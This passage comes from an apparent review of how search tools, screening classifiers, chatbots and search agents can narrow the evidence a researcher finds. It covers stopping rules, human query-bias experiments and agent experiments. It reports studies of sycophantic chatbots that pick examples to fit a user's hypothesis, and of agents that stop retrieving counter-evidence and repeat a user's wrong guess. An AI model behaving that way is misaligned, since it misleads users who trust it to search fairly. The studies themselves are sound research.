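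A seed has less influence as more papers are labelled. In the 48 seed runs, the second-hardest paper turned up after about 528 records. From then on, every run had labelled essentially the same 47 relevant papers, so the classifiers were nearly identical and reached the last paper at nearly the same point. The feature extractor, by contrast, determines in every round where each paper lies relative to all the others. If it places a relevant paper far from the other relevant ones, labelling more of those doesn't help much. Byrne and colleagues did not examine why their hard papers were hard, but they suggest that such a paper may be unlike the other relevant ones, as P4 was, or that the original team may have mislabelled it.

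This is good evidence against the idea that the first paper a searcher picks locks in the rest of the review, at least in a closed pool. But it comes from one dataset, which Byrne and colleagues acknowledge may have contained one odd paper. There is also some evidence on the other side. *Evaluation of Seed Set Selection Approaches and Active Learning Strategies* (Mahoney, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) compared five ways of choosing a seed set of 500 documents, using about 115,000 rounds of training on four sets of documents from real legal matters. In most cases the choice mattered little, but it mattered significantly when relevant documents were scarce or when the tool always selected the top-ranked documents. Literature screening usually meets both conditions.

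The two results may be compatible. Mahoney and colleagues measured how much people had to review to reach 75 per cent recall, so their result reflects the early rounds, when runs from different seeds still differ. Byrne and colleagues looked at the papers that come last, after the runs have converged. If so, a poor seed would slow the start of a review without changing which papers a screener finds by continuing long enough.

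### Where a stopping rule fails

Few screeners are that patient, since the purpose of ranking is to avoid reading the whole pool. Byrne and colleagues describe a screener who has read 1,000 records, has 4,000 left, and stops after 100 irrelevant records in a row. A relevant paper that the classifier ranks much lower would stay unread, and she would have no sign that it was there.

In their seed runs, the five hardest papers came up, on average, at records 280, 358, 462, 528 and 1,318. The table shows the results of applying several rules to those positions.

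| Stopping rule | Record at which screening stops | Relevant papers found, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 50 irrelevant in a row | 330 | 44 of 48 |
| 100 irrelevant in a row | 458 | 45 of 48 |
| 50 in a row, and at least 10 per cent of the pool read | 592 | 47 of 48 |
| 500 irrelevant in a row | 1,028 | 47 of 48 |

Individual runs would differ by a few dozen records, but none of these rules comes near the 48th and last paper. A screener would have to read 790 irrelevant records in a row to reach it. Recall is above 90 per cent in every row, and the strictest two rules meet the usual standard. That is good enough if the missing paper is a further study of the same kind as the others, but not if it refutes them.

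The third row is close to what careful teams do. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (2026) reports a live review that followed a published four-part rule. Screeners stopped once they had found every paper they already knew to be important, read at least 10 per cent of the pool, read at least twice as many records as they estimated to be relevant, and read 50 irrelevant records in a row. *The AI risk repository*, which presents a database of risks from artificial intelligence, aimed to follow the same rule. The first condition protects only the counter-evidence that a team already knows about.

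The deception review also shows how imprecise an estimate from a small sample can be. Its team labelled a random 158 of its 15,808 records and found eight relevant, which implies about 800 in the whole pool. Two screeners then continued until they had met the four conditions, for a total of 1,693 records, 381 of them relevant. The sample implies that more than half of the relevant records were still unread, but this estimate is weak. Eight out of 158 is compatible with anything from roughly 350 to 1,500 relevant records, and a run of 50 irrelevant records suggests that the true number is near the low end. Still, the rule does not require a team to compare the number found with the number estimated. *When to stop reviewing*, a validation of stopping rules in the screening tool ASReview, makes the same general point about estimates from small samples.

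Late papers also occur outside the software review. The 2026 evaluation *Don't Stop Me Now, `Cause I'm Having a Good Time Screening* simulated 223 runs on 81 datasets. To reach 99 per cent recall, a screener would have had to read 32 per cent of the pool at the first quartile of runs, 49 per cent at the median and 66 per cent at the third quartile. These figures assume an ideal rule that stops screening as soon as recall reaches 99 per cent.

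Published reviews often give too little detail for a reader to judge the risk. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* examined reviews from three organisations known for strict methods. Of the 96 reviews that used software to exclude records no one had read, 57 did not state their stopping rule, and only seven discussed the bias or limitations this might introduce.

### What missed papers do to the conclusions

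A review can miss papers and still reach the right answer. Norman, Leeflang and colleagues (2019) tested how often this happens in *Measuring the impact of screening automation on meta-analyses of diagnostic test accuracy*. A meta-analysis pools the results of several studies. For a medical test, it estimates the share of ill people the test detects and the share of healthy people it clears. Norman and colleagues replayed the screening for 48 reviews by Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews in medicine. They ranked the records with a method closely related to Cormack and Grossman's, using each review's protocol as the seed. In the 400 meta-analyses with at least three studies, they recalculated the estimate each time the screening found a relevant study and measured how far it was from the final estimate.

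They then tried stopping early, when the estimate had settled, 15 relevant studies had turned up, or 1,000 records had gone by without another relevant study. For the main meta-analysis in each review, they found an average of 70 per cent of the relevant studies after about 30 per cent of the reading. The average error was 1.3 percentage points, less than the 2 points that Norman and colleagues expect when someone repeats the original calculation. But a single meta-analysis could be off by as much as 8 points, even with a conservative threshold.

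Norman and colleagues argue that completeness and bias are separate matters. A search that finds a random half of the studies gives a less precise estimate than a full search, but not a biased one. They ran the same screening in ranked and random order, which allows a direct check for bias. When they stopped after ten relevant studies, the average error was 3.1 points in ranked order and 3.2 points in random order, though ranked order required reading only 4 per cent of the records instead of 54. If the ranker had put studies with flattering results first, the ranked estimates would have been further off.

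Of all the simulations, this one comes closest to measuring stance, and it showed no narrowing. The subject probably contributed to this result, since an abstract reporting that a test performs badly is likely to use the same words as one reporting that it performs well. The result may not hold for subjects where doubters use different words.

In meta-analyses of five or more studies, the last study to arrive moved the estimate by up to 16 points, compared with at most 2 points in those of twenty or more. Missing one paper is therefore much riskier in a small literature.

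In *Decoding semi-automated title-abstract screening*, Gates, Gates and colleagues (2020) found that missing one study could change the conclusion of a meta-analysis. They trained Abstrackr, a screening tool, on 200 labelled records per review and had it predict the rest, with a second reviewer checking every exclusion. This missed between zero and three studies in each systematic review. One missed study appeared in eight meta-analyses, and removing it changed one of them considerably. The pooled effect shrank from −1.53 (confidence interval −2.92 to −0.15) to −1.17 (−2.70 to 0.36). Because the new interval included zero, a reader of the shortened review would have concluded that the effect might not exist.

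Abstrackr also missed some kinds of study more often than others. Across all 16 of Gates and colleagues' reviews, it correctly predicted 91 per cent of the relevant trials as relevant but only 79 per cent of the observational studies. It also did worse on studies at low risk of bias (80 per cent) than on the others (88 per cent), which Gates and colleagues call paradoxical. If a field's observational studies tend to disagree with its trials, a tool that errs this way would tilt the evidence towards the trials, whatever anyone believed.

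Human screeners lose papers as well. Waffenschmidt, Sieben and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews*, had three people screen each of 11 searches independently, two of them with ranking tools. Had those two stopped halfway through, they would have seen an average of 88 per cent of the relevant citations with one tool and 66 per cent with the other. In a separate analysis, the researchers counted 29 studies that individual screeners had wrongly rejected over the whole search. Checking reference lists and study registries would have recovered 24 of them, and the loss of the other five changed no overall conclusion.

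*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a live review of AI in breast-cancer screening, had a less reassuring result. The team first screened 1,743 records with a fixed set of rules. They then applied a second, independently specified procedure, resolved the 250 disagreements, and recovered three eligible studies that the first pass had missed. Two of them are now among the more consequential in the review. Both cases, like most of the reassuring ones, rest on a handful of papers, so a typical error of a point or two is a poor guide to the risk for any one review.

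### Language models as screeners

Many recent simulations replace the classifier with a language model that screens each record separately against the inclusion criteria. The model doesn't need to learn from earlier decisions, so there is no feedback loop. The searcher's framing affects the results through the criteria instead of through feedback.

*Accuracy of Large Language Models for Literature Screening in Thoracic Surgery* reports that the models excluded papers more often as the inclusion criteria became more complex, because they applied every condition strictly. Human screeners usually let a doubtful record through to the full-text stage. After examining the wrongly excluded papers, the researchers loosened the wording of the prompts, and recall rose to 0.98. That figure probably overstates recall, since they revised the prompts to fix the errors they had just examined. The confidence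 interval is also wide, from 0.74 to 1.00. Still, the wording of a question evidently affects which papers a language model excludes, so a reviewer who writes her hypothesis into the criteria may lose papers that frame the subject another way, even without relevance feedback.

### Papers that the search never collected

Every recall figure so far is based only on the relevant papers in the original team's pool, and those teams missed some. *Reliability of meta-analyses in ecology and evolution* found that published meta-analyses on sexual signals in animals missed, on average, at least 10 per cent of the studies they should have included. A simulation that replays such a review gives a tool perfect recall if it finds all the studies the review included.

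Preparing a benchmark can remove more papers. *SESR-Eval* (2025), a benchmark for screening with language models, dropped 5,418 records, 13.6 per cent of the total, because they had no abstract. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) removed 4,160 of its 5,291 initial records in a preliminary screen by title. It also left out the papers that the team later found by following citations. People follow citations partly to find work that their search terms missed, so those papers are the most likely to use different terms. A paper like P4 would probably be among them.

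*Comparing the performance of narrow vs. broad search strategies* fed the results of different database searches into ASReview and counted how many records a screener would read to reach 95 per cent recall. It measured recall against the included articles that the search had retrieved, so a narrow search was not penalized for missing relevant papers.

The simulated screener is a further simplification because it repeats the original team's final decisions, with no fatigue, changes of mind or hypothesis. Simulations therefore test ranking and steering but not the searcher's own choice of what to keep, which can matter. Byrne and colleagues mention earlier work on medical guidelines in which the ranking performed better with labels from research methodologists than with labels from clinicians. Some papers that the clinicians called relevant came up very late, and the methodologists had not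 included them.

The stability that Byrne and colleagues found across seeds also depends on the closed pool. Their 48 runs converged because every run drew on the same 5,920 records and eventually collected the same labels. Open searches that start from different papers may not converge.

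## Experiments on people searching for evidence

Experiments with people can show how a searcher's beliefs affect the search and whether the results change those beliefs, which simulated screening cannot. Experimenters give people a question, record the search terms they type and ask what they believe afterwards. Leung and Urminsky ran the largest project of this kind, with 21 studies. They recruited 9,906 people and analysed the answers of 8,877, after excluding, among others, those who failed attention checks or typed irrelevant search terms. They propose that people's beliefs shape their queries and the queries shape the results, so searching changes the beliefs little. They call this the narrow search effect and test its steps separately.

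### From beliefs to queries

In one study, 768 online participants rated their beliefs about six topics, including the health effects of caffeine, future crime rates and the impact of nuclear energy. They then wrote the search terms they would use to learn more. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis rated the direction of each term from 1 (for caffeine, towards health risks) to 7 (towards health benefits). Leung and Urminsky call a term directionally narrow if its rating differs from the midpoint. Scientific American's *How You Search the Internet Can Reinforce Your Beliefs* quotes two of the participants' terms, "caffeine negative effects" and "benefits of caffeine".

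People who thought well of caffeine tended to write queries about its benefits, and the same pattern appeared in all six topics. The correlation between people's beliefs and the direction of their queries ranged from 0.13 to 0.24. It was 0.34 in another study, in which 713 people each picked a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about.

These relationships are weak, with prior belief accounting for 2 to 12 per cent of the variation in query direction (the squared correlations). Most participants wrote neutral queries. Directionally narrow queries made up 34 per cent for the economic effects of coronavirus, 25 per cent for caffeine and 9 per cent for crime. People's beliefs do affect their queries, but a typical single query gives a search tool little slant to reinforce.

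Real searches look similar. Of the 73 most common caffeine searches on Google, 26 per cent were directionally narrow. In the weeks after the 2020 US election, the higher a state's Republican vote share, the more likely people there were to search for "Trump won" rather than "Biden won", with a correlation of 0.53 across states. This correlation is larger partly because averaging over each state removes the differences between individuals.

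### From queries to beliefs

Leung and Urminsky assigned search queries at random to isolate their effect, since someone who chooses to search for "nuclear energy is good" may already like nuclear energy. In six studies with 1,658 people, each participant ran one of two opposite queries on Google and then rated the topic. In all six, beliefs differed in the direction of the assigned query. The effect size d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, ranged from 0.29 for crime rates to 1.39 for nuclear energy. For caffeine, the average belief on a seven-point scale was 5.06 after a query about benefits, 3.51 after one about risks and 4.43 after one about both.

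The wording of the assigned query might have influenced people's beliefs regardless of the results they saw. To test this, the researchers told 251 people that they were seeing results for one of the three caffeine queries but showed everyone the same balanced page. Beliefs did not differ between the groups, so the earlier differences came from the content of the results.

A further study let 674 people write their own query about a food they had chosen, then secretly showed them results for either that food's health benefits or its health risks. The groups' mean scores afterwards were 4.30 and 3.62. The article reports an effect size of 1.97, but its test statistic (t = 4.51 with 672 degrees of freedom) implies a modest effect of about 0.35. The 1.97 is probably the standard deviation, since dividing the 0.68 difference between the groups by 1.97 also gives 0.35. A difference of this kind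 can still influence what people do. In a laboratory study of 346 Dutch students, 52 per cent of those assigned to search for caffeine's benefits chose a caffeinated drink to take home, against 36 per cent of those who searched for its risks.

The results look similar when a language model writes the answer. Leung and Urminsky showed 774 people ChatGPT's reply to one of eight one-sided queries. The replies mentioned the other side, and the one on caffeine's benefits ended by warning about insomnia and a fast heartbeat. Beliefs still moved towards the query by about half a standard deviation for gas prices, crime and nuclear energy. They moved for caffeine too, but the reported effect size is too small for the reported significance level. If the researcher studying teenagers and phones asks for a summary of the harms, a closing sentence about contrary findings probably won't balance the summary.

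In nearly all of these comparisons, researchers chose a one-sided query and showed people its results, but most people don't write such queries themselves. The fairest test of the whole process, from prior belief to query to later belief, is therefore a study in which 751 people rated their beliefs about caffeine, wrote a query, searched and rated their beliefs again. Half searched with their own query and half with "caffeine health benefits and risks". Each additional point of prior belief predicted 0.64 points of later belief in the first group and 0.55 in the second. At these rates, two people who began four points apart would end about 2.6 points apart after searching with their own queries and 2.2 points apart after the broad search.

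The broad query therefore weakened the influence of prior beliefs by about 14 per cent. Leung and Urminsky also estimated that the direction of the query accounted for 0.045 of the 0.64, or 7 per cent. Both estimates are statistically distinguishable from zero, but beliefs persisted after the search mostly for other reasons. For example, a person may know something about caffeine that one page of results does not overturn.

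### Two kinds of confirmation bias

Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that agrees with what one already believes, can lead people to ask questions whose likely answer is yes, or to give more weight to the parts of mixed evidence that suit them. Leung and Urminsky cite a classic experiment of the second kind, in which people who read mixed evidence on capital punishment mostly accepted the findings that supported their own side. A search tool that returns broader results can correct a lopsided question, but will do little for someone who discounts the findings they disagree with.

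In four studies, Leung and Urminsky asked participants why they had chosen their query, and only 5 to 11 per cent said it was to support what they already believed. Leaving these people out barely changed the results. In the study where people chose a food, for example, the correlation fell from 0.34 to 0.31.

An older idea in psychology explains how people can look for confirmation without wanting it. In Peter Wason's rule discovery task, participants see the numbers 2, 4, 6 and try to find the rule behind them by proposing other triples. Someone who suspects "even numbers going up by two" will usually propose a triple like 8, 10, 12 and hear that it fits, because the true rule is any increasing sequence. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, describe this habit as a positive test strategy, in which people look for cases that would occur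 if their hypothesis were true. This is often a sensible way to gather information, but it misleads when the hypothesis is a special case of the truth, since every test then succeeds. A researcher who types "phones delay sleep" is doing something similar, because the most natural way to ask for papers on her hypothesis is to state it.

People's motives are hard to measure by asking them, and some people do set out to confirm what they already believe. In *When the source is a bot*, researchers watched people decide whether disposable bamboo utensils were better for the environment than recyclable plastic ones. One participant, who thought only reusable utensils were acceptable, said they needed to find some disadvantages of bamboo and typed "bamboo utensils disadvantages".

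There is also evidence that the searcher's motive matters less than one might expect. *Can “Googling” correct misbelief?* reports an experiment that told some participants to search for support for what they were already inclined to believe. Online search reduced false beliefs on average whatever the instruction, and the reduction was largest among people inclined to believe the misinformation who had been given this instruction. Searching also worsened participants' feelings towards South Korea and the Korean minority in Japan. If most web pages on a claim are accurate, a search for support may still turn up the correction, much as the paper that came first on every list in the worked example refuted the searcher in her own vocabulary.

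The evidence on bias in reading is less clear. *Characterizing the Influence of Confirmation Bias on Web Search Behavior* found that the bias depended on the reader's skill with online health information. Among people with low skill, those with a negative prior belief spent less time on the results page than a neutral group and opened fewer pages that contradicted them. Among people with high skill, the pattern reversed. Beliefs hardly changed in either group. Leung and Urminsky conclude from their studies that selective reading did not cancel the benefit of broader results, though they expect it to matter more on politically charged topics.

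### Searching by conversation

Chat interfaces change how people write queries. In *Generative Echo Chamber?*, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) asked 115 Americans to research a contested policy, such as forgiving student debt, and write a short essay. Each participant used one of three systems: a conventional search page, a chatbot built on GPT-4, or the same chatbot with links to its sources. All three drew on the same 47 documents per topic (18 in favour, 20 against and 9 neutral) and retrieved them without regard to stance.

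The researchers coded each query as agreeing with the participant's prior attitude, disagreeing with it, or neutral, then subtracted the percentage of disagreeing queries from the percentage of agreeing ones. The difference was 1.5 percentage points with web search, 15 with the chatbot, and 16 when the chatbot gave references. Chat queries were wordier and expressed more opinion, perhaps because people tend to argue or agree with a conversation partner.

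Despite the slanted questions, attitudes did not change measurably in any group, and the essays leaned towards their writers' prior views by the same 35 per cent under all three systems. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the neutral systems kept supplying balanced material however people phrased their questions. That fits the view that a slanted query narrows the evidence only if the ranker responds to the slant. However, the chatbot users favoured a new article on their own side over an opposing one by a wider margin than the web searchers did.

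Web searchers clicked on more articles that agreed with them (4.5 on average) than articles that did not (3.3). Chatbot users had no list to choose from, but they spent longer on answers that agreed with them (117 seconds) than on those that did not (79 seconds). These differences arose from a balanced collection and are the most direct evidence here of which papers a person would keep from a balanced list.

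A second experiment comes closer to a feedback loop. Sharma and colleagues gave some participants a chatbot that shared their opinion and others one that opposed it. The agreeing chatbot retrieved only agreeing and neutral documents and was instructed to give slanted answers. Across 223 participants, including those from the neutral chatbot groups of the first experiment, the excess of agreeing queries was 43 per cent with the agreeing chatbot, 16 per cent with the neutral one and 12 per cent with the opposing one. Agreeable answers led people to ask more one-sided questions, so the steering link worked through the person rather than the ranking formula. The opposing chatbot had little effect on people's queries, but it made their essays more balanced, though that difference was only borderline significant.

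Conversation may also reduce how much people read beyond the answer. In seven experiments with 10,462 participants, *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025) found that people reported shallower knowledge after reading a model's summary than after a web search, even when the summary included live links. *Can You Tell Me?* (2026) found that people did worse on yes-or-no health questions when the AI-written answer above the search results was wrong.

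### Several rounds

The longest study, *Learning by Chatting?* (Mittal, Blodgett and Liao, 2026), asked participants to learn about nutrition and meal planning over eight days, using either ChatGPT or Google with its AI summaries turned off. Participants kept diaries, which the researchers coded for how each day's search had gone.

| Behaviour in diary entries | ChatGPT | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Began with a narrow query | 33% | 4% |
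| Browsed without a specific need | 9% | 44% |
| Chose sources by credibility | 0% | 31% |
| Checked a claim against another source | 3% | 19% |

Mittal and colleagues used "narrow" in a different sense, for queries that were specific or personal, such as asking how much protein someone of a given height and weight should eat. Such queries need not favour either side of a dispute. The diaries do show how a loop can form without relevance feedback. Participants reopened the previous day's conversation instead of starting a new one, and ChatGPT used details it had saved about them to tailor its replies even to broad questions.

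The evidence is limited, though. Only 14 of the 40 people assigned to ChatGPT finished, as did 21 of the 40 assigned to Google. The Google group scored higher on a final knowledge test, 12.9 against 11.6, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers also warn against treating the diary counts as measurements, since diaries include only what people happen to mention.

Batista and Griffiths offer a mathematical account of what several rounds with an agreeable source do to a reasonable person. Suppose a user has seen some evidence d₀ and gives each hypothesis h a probability p(h | d₀). She picks one, h*, and tells the chatbot. A fair source would reply with an example drawn from the world. An agreeable source draws its example from p(d | h*), as if her hypothesis were true. She doesn't know this, so she updates in the ordinary way by Bayes' rule:

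p(h | d₀, d₁) ∝ p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀)

Averaged over the hypotheses a user might have picked and the examples she might have received, her belief does not change, because the examples arrive in the proportions she already expected. But any single user keeps getting examples that fit the hypothesis she happened to state, and becomes surer of it.

Suppose the phone researcher gives a 70 per cent chance to the hypothesis that phones harm sleep. She also believes that 80 per cent of studies would report harm if the hypothesis were true, and 40 per cent if it were false. If it is in fact false, a tool that sampled fairly would show her about four studies in ten reporting harm, and after ten studies her belief would fall to about 5 per cent. A tool that drew its studies as if she were right would show her about eight in ten, and her belief would rise above 98 per cent. She reasons the same way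 in both cases, but the second tool misleads her because she assumes it samples fairly.

In one experiment, 557 people had three rounds with a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 to work out the rule behind 2, 4, 6, which was that all three numbers must be even. After each guess, the chatbot showed another triple. When the chatbot behaved as it ordinarily does, 5.9 per cent of participants found the rule, about as few as the 8.4 per cent who found it when the chatbot was instructed to show only triples that confirmed their guess. When it showed random even triples regardless of the guess, 29.5 per cent found the rule. Over the three rounds, users of the ordinary chatbot became slightly more confident, by 5 points on a 100-point scale, while the confidence of those who saw random triples fell by 57 points.

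More people dropped out of the random condition than the confirming one before giving a final confidence rating (16 per cent against 2 per cent), which could have distorted the comparison somewhat. A larger problem is applying the result to literature review, because a chatbot can invent number triples to suit any guess, while a search tool can only return papers that exist. A search tool would mislead people as in the model only if it ranked papers higher for agreeing with the stated hypothesis.

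### Remedies tested on people

Leung and Urminsky tried several ways to weaken the link between what people believe and what they find. Participants gave all the belief ratings in the table just after finishing a search.

| Remedy | People | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A second search in one's own words | 130 | Final beliefs correlated 0.73 with initial ones, against 0.58 after a single search |
| Thinking beforehand about the opposite query | 431 | The gap between the "benefits" and "risks" groups shrank from 1.67 to 0.87 points |
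| Replacing one's own results with balanced ones | 770 | Average belief that thinking abilities hold up with age rose from 3.28 to 3.88 |
| Alternating one's own results with balanced ones | 193 | Average belief about caffeine rose from 4.22 to 4.72 |
| Instructing a chatbot to give a balanced answer | 793 | Average belief about thinking abilities and age rose from 3.40 to 3.98 |

The second search is the closest this project comes to testing another round of the feedback loop. It did not help, which suggests that people don't notice the slant in their first results and correct for it. With 130 participants, the study could have missed a moderate improvement, but the correlation moved in the wrong direction.

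Thinking about the opposite query roughly halved the effect of the assigned one, but only if people did it before searching. Researchers have also tried such instructions on AI agents. *Confirmation bias* (2025) tested similar help for people, giving them AI-written research questions as a guide while they checked a language model's answers to difficult questions. The guidance did not improve their accuracy overall and reduced it in the first wave of participants, perhaps because the research questions were poor or took up attention.

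Broadening the results worked more reliably. In each of these studies, participants rated the broader results as useful and relevant as those for their own query, so a tool could show them without users finding it less useful. In a separate survey, 84 per cent of 101 people wanted a "Search Broadly" button. Leung and Urminsky also noticed that Microsoft's AI-assisted Bing sometimes broadened queries by itself, turning "nuclear energy is good" into "nuclear energy pros and cons". It did so inconsistently, and the narrow search effect for caffeine also appeared on Bing.

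Calling broader results a remedy overstates the evidence. The studies of broader results compare average beliefs between groups, so they show that a different page of results leads to different beliefs, but not that people with mistaken views corrected them. Only the earlier study with the broad caffeine query tested whether prior beliefs had less influence, and the change was small. Broadening results can also bring in inaccurate content, and Leung told Biz New Orleans in *Tulane Study Reveals Online Searches Reinforce Bias* that the team still needs to find out when this would happen.

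The balanced query also required someone to know both sides. "Caffeine health risks and benefits" is easy to write because both positions are widely known. The phone researcher might write "phones and sleep, harms and benefits", which would bring up studies that find no harm but could still miss those arguing that insomnia comes first. She would need to know about that position, and probably its vocabulary, to search for it. Alternating results from two such queries could miss the same studies.

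### Researchers as participants

Nearly all of these participants were members of the public, paid small sums to look up everyday topics. The effect could be stronger or weaker in researchers, who know more rival hypotheses and read results more critically, but may have spent years on one answer and have careers that depend on it. *A plea for minimally biased naturalistic philosophy* quotes the psychologist Roy Baumeister, who thought literature reviews were especially prone to confirmation bias because writing one involves "an aggressive search for evidence that fits the hypothesized pattern".

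Professional training doesn't remove the effect of prior beliefs. Lau and Coiera (2007), who studied clinicians, remarked that little or no research had examined whether people experience cognitive biases while searching. *Manipulating Google's Knowledge Graph Box to Counter Biased Information Processing* later summarized evidence that clinicians' beliefs before a search influenced their decisions after it, as did a document's position in the search results and the time they spent on it.

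Few experiments study researchers, and most of those test something other than the narrowing of evidence. *LitPivot* (2026) had 17 computer and information scientists develop research ideas with an AI assistant, but both versions of the tool offered the same set of about 100 papers, and participants could not add their own. This makes the comparison fair, but it excludes any effect of the researchers' queries on what they find.

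Buck, Caesar and colleagues (2026) studied a task closer to a real review in *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment*. Thirteen climate scientists used an assistant based on Google's Gemini models to assess whether a major system of Atlantic currents is stable, a subject on which observations and climate models conflict. The assistant drafted each section using a prepared collection of about 1,660 papers. The scientists then revised the drafts and could add papers by uploading them or searching.

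The scientists went beyond the references the tool had shown them. The drafts cited 26 references, the revised sections 79 and the final merged report 67. Part of the increase from draft to revision reflects longer text, since the word count more than doubled, but references per thousand words also rose, from about 7.5 to 9.6. The section on evidence for a slowdown of the currents gained the most, going from 7 references to 31. This is a single case with no comparison group, and the scientists were also co-authors of the paper. Still, it counts against the idea that researchers passively accept the first list, at least when they are experienced, work alongside colleagues and know that the subject is disputed. Buck and colleagues did not report how many of the added papers disagreed with the draft, so the increase could have widened the range of views or only added support for one side.

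*Making Sense of Animal-to-Human Drug Development Evidence* (2026) reports interviews with people who judge whether results in animals will carry over to patients. They described using AI mostly to write search strings or get a first overview of a topic. Several checked its output against the original papers or another tool, and one had stopped using it to find literature after meeting too many invented sources. Another said AI might systematically present animal evidence as more applicable to humans than the studies support. Checking one tool against another would not reveal a slant that both shared. To notice it, a reader would need to know the field well enough to recognize that studies were missing.

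## Experiments on AI agents searching for evidence

A search agent writes its own queries and chooses which results to open. When people search, their beliefs can bias both steps. Experimenters can run the same agent hundreds of times, change one detail between runs, and log every query, result and opened document. They can then see where the agent missed a piece of counter-evidence, as well as whether its answer was wrong.

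### Invented worlds with known answers

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested ten models in 1,000 small fictional worlds. Each world consisted of a question, its correct answer and 19 to 29 documents, typically 17 or 18 words long. A program generated the worlds, including their people and events, so the models could not answer from memory, and Xiao and Yu knew which answer each document supported. The agent could run a keyword search, which returned the titles and nine-word snippets of up to three documents, or open one document at a time to read it in full. It could make at most 3, 8 or 12 of these tool calls, depending on the experiment, before it had to answer.

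In one world, the question is "Who was the author of the Tannerholt Meridian Tables?" Three records from the time support Dagny Vantiel, the correct answer. Three later documents credit Maren Corvane, and the rest are unrelated. In one run the user asks only the question, and in another the user adds that they believe the answer is Maren Corvane but aren't sure, and asks the agent to check. The documents, the tools and the limit of eight calls stay the same, so a consistent difference between the two runs across 200 such worlds must come from what the user added.

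### A misleading first result and a dead end

Before studying the user's beliefs, Xiao and Yu varied the order of the search results. The first page always held the same three documents: one supporting the wrong answer, one supporting the right answer and one neutral. Only the order of the two opposing documents changed. The agent had three calls, enough to search once and open two documents. Nine of the ten models gave the wrong answer more often when the misleading document came first. The increase ranged from 7.6 percentage points (GLM-5) to 66 points (MiniMax M2.5). The tenth model, Claude Fable 5, returned too many empty responses for a reliable estimate.

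The models failed in different ways. With the misleading document on top, Claude Opus 5 opened the document supporting the right answer in only 58 of 200 runs. It never gave the wrong answer in those runs, but gave it in 43 per cent of the other runs. GPT-5.6 Sol opened the right document in 193 of 200 runs and still gave the wrong answer in 69 per cent of those runs.

When Xiao and Yu put all the evidence into the prompt and removed the search tool, the order of the evidence made no detectable difference to nine of the ten models. But the prompt held three documents for the right answer and two for the wrong one, while the first page of search results showed one of each. The majority in the prompt may partly explain why order had so little effect.

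In another experiment, the agent began with a record of up to ten earlier steps that had followed a false trail. For example, one task was to find which organisation the curator of the Norwick Trials founded, but the earlier steps had investigated the event's organising committee. Xiao and Yu recorded whether the agent later switched to a search that reached the useful trail. Seven models were 3.6 to 17.4 points less likely to switch after a ten-step false trail than after an equally long history of irrelevant searches. Qwen3-Next switched in 87 per cent of runs after the irrelevant history and in 23.5 per cent after the false trail, while MiniMax showed no effect. Telling an agent that someone else had done the earlier work made no detectable difference. A researcher who reopens yesterday's conversation, as ChatGPT users did in the eight-day diary study, may therefore lead the agent to continue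 an old line of search as well as an old topic.

*Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of ranking order on real studies, using 200 questions from medical systematic reviews and their 3,169 studies. The researchers scored each study from −1 to 1 according to whether it found that the treatment lowered or raised the outcome. Two open models searched for four rounds, once with the supporting studies ranked first and once with the opposing ones first. The average score of the studies an agent read differed by 0.24 between the two orders. That figure averages absolute differences, so it includes chance variation between runs, which may be why the gap is about 0.04 in another analysis in the same article.

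The effect was larger in Open Deep Research, a public agent that searched for evidence on 36 claims from PERSPECTRUM, a collection of debatable claims with arguments on both sides. After two documents, the averages under the two orders differed by 0.58. Each pair of runs began with the same query, but by the fourth search the queries differed in 64 per cent of pairs and the sequence of opened documents differed in 75 per cent. The agent's early reading thus affected its later queries, which is a feedback loop even though no ranking formula learns from the documents it opens.

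### A wrong guess from the user

The experiment with the Tannerholt Meridian Tables most closely resembles a researcher giving an agent her hypothesis. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between runs with the user's wrong guess and runs with no guess. Counter-evidence here means any document that supports the right answer.

| Model | Accuracy lost | Drop in runs that retrieved counter-evidence | Drop in runs that opened counter-evidence |
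|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | none detected | none detected | none detected |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | none detected | none detected | none detected |
| Claude Opus 5 | none detected | none detected | none detected |

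Xiao and Yu left out Fable 5 again because it returned more empty responses in one condition than in the other. For Opus 5 and Sonnet 4.6, the data rule out a loss of more than five points. A search agent can therefore be given a wrong hypothesis and still answer about as well as it would have without one, at least in a small world where the counter-evidence is easy to find.

A correct guess from the user raised accuracy in most models, by up to 30.5 points. Luna gained the most from a correct guess and lost the most from a wrong one. On these figures, Luna would do better with a user's guess than without one if users were right more than about 59 per cent of the time. An agent that relies on the user's hypothesis may therefore do well on settled questions, where users are usually right, and badly on disputed questions, which most need a review.

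Xiao and Yu also asked agents to state their own hypothesis before searching. This changed accuracy by −6.0 to +9.5 points, and only GLM-5's improvement was detectable. The result doesn't show that agents handle their own hypotheses better than a user's, because a model asked about invented people has little to base a guess on and would seldom name the wrong candidate.

### Three places where counter-evidence is lost

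An agent can fail to use counter-evidence when the search never retrieves it, when the agent retrieves it but doesn't open it, or when the agent opens it and still gives the wrong answer.

When the user guessed wrong, Luna and Sol mostly failed to retrieve counter-evidence. Luna retrieved it in 76 per cent of worlds without a guess and in 20.5 per cent with a wrong guess. When Luna did retrieve counter-evidence, it always opened the evidence, and then gave the user's wrong answer in only 12 per cent of runs. Its queries explain much of the drop in retrieval. With a wrong guess, the share of queries containing the wrong candidate's name rose from 14 to 79 per cent, and the share of searches that returned mostly documents for that candidate rose from 40 to 84 per cent.

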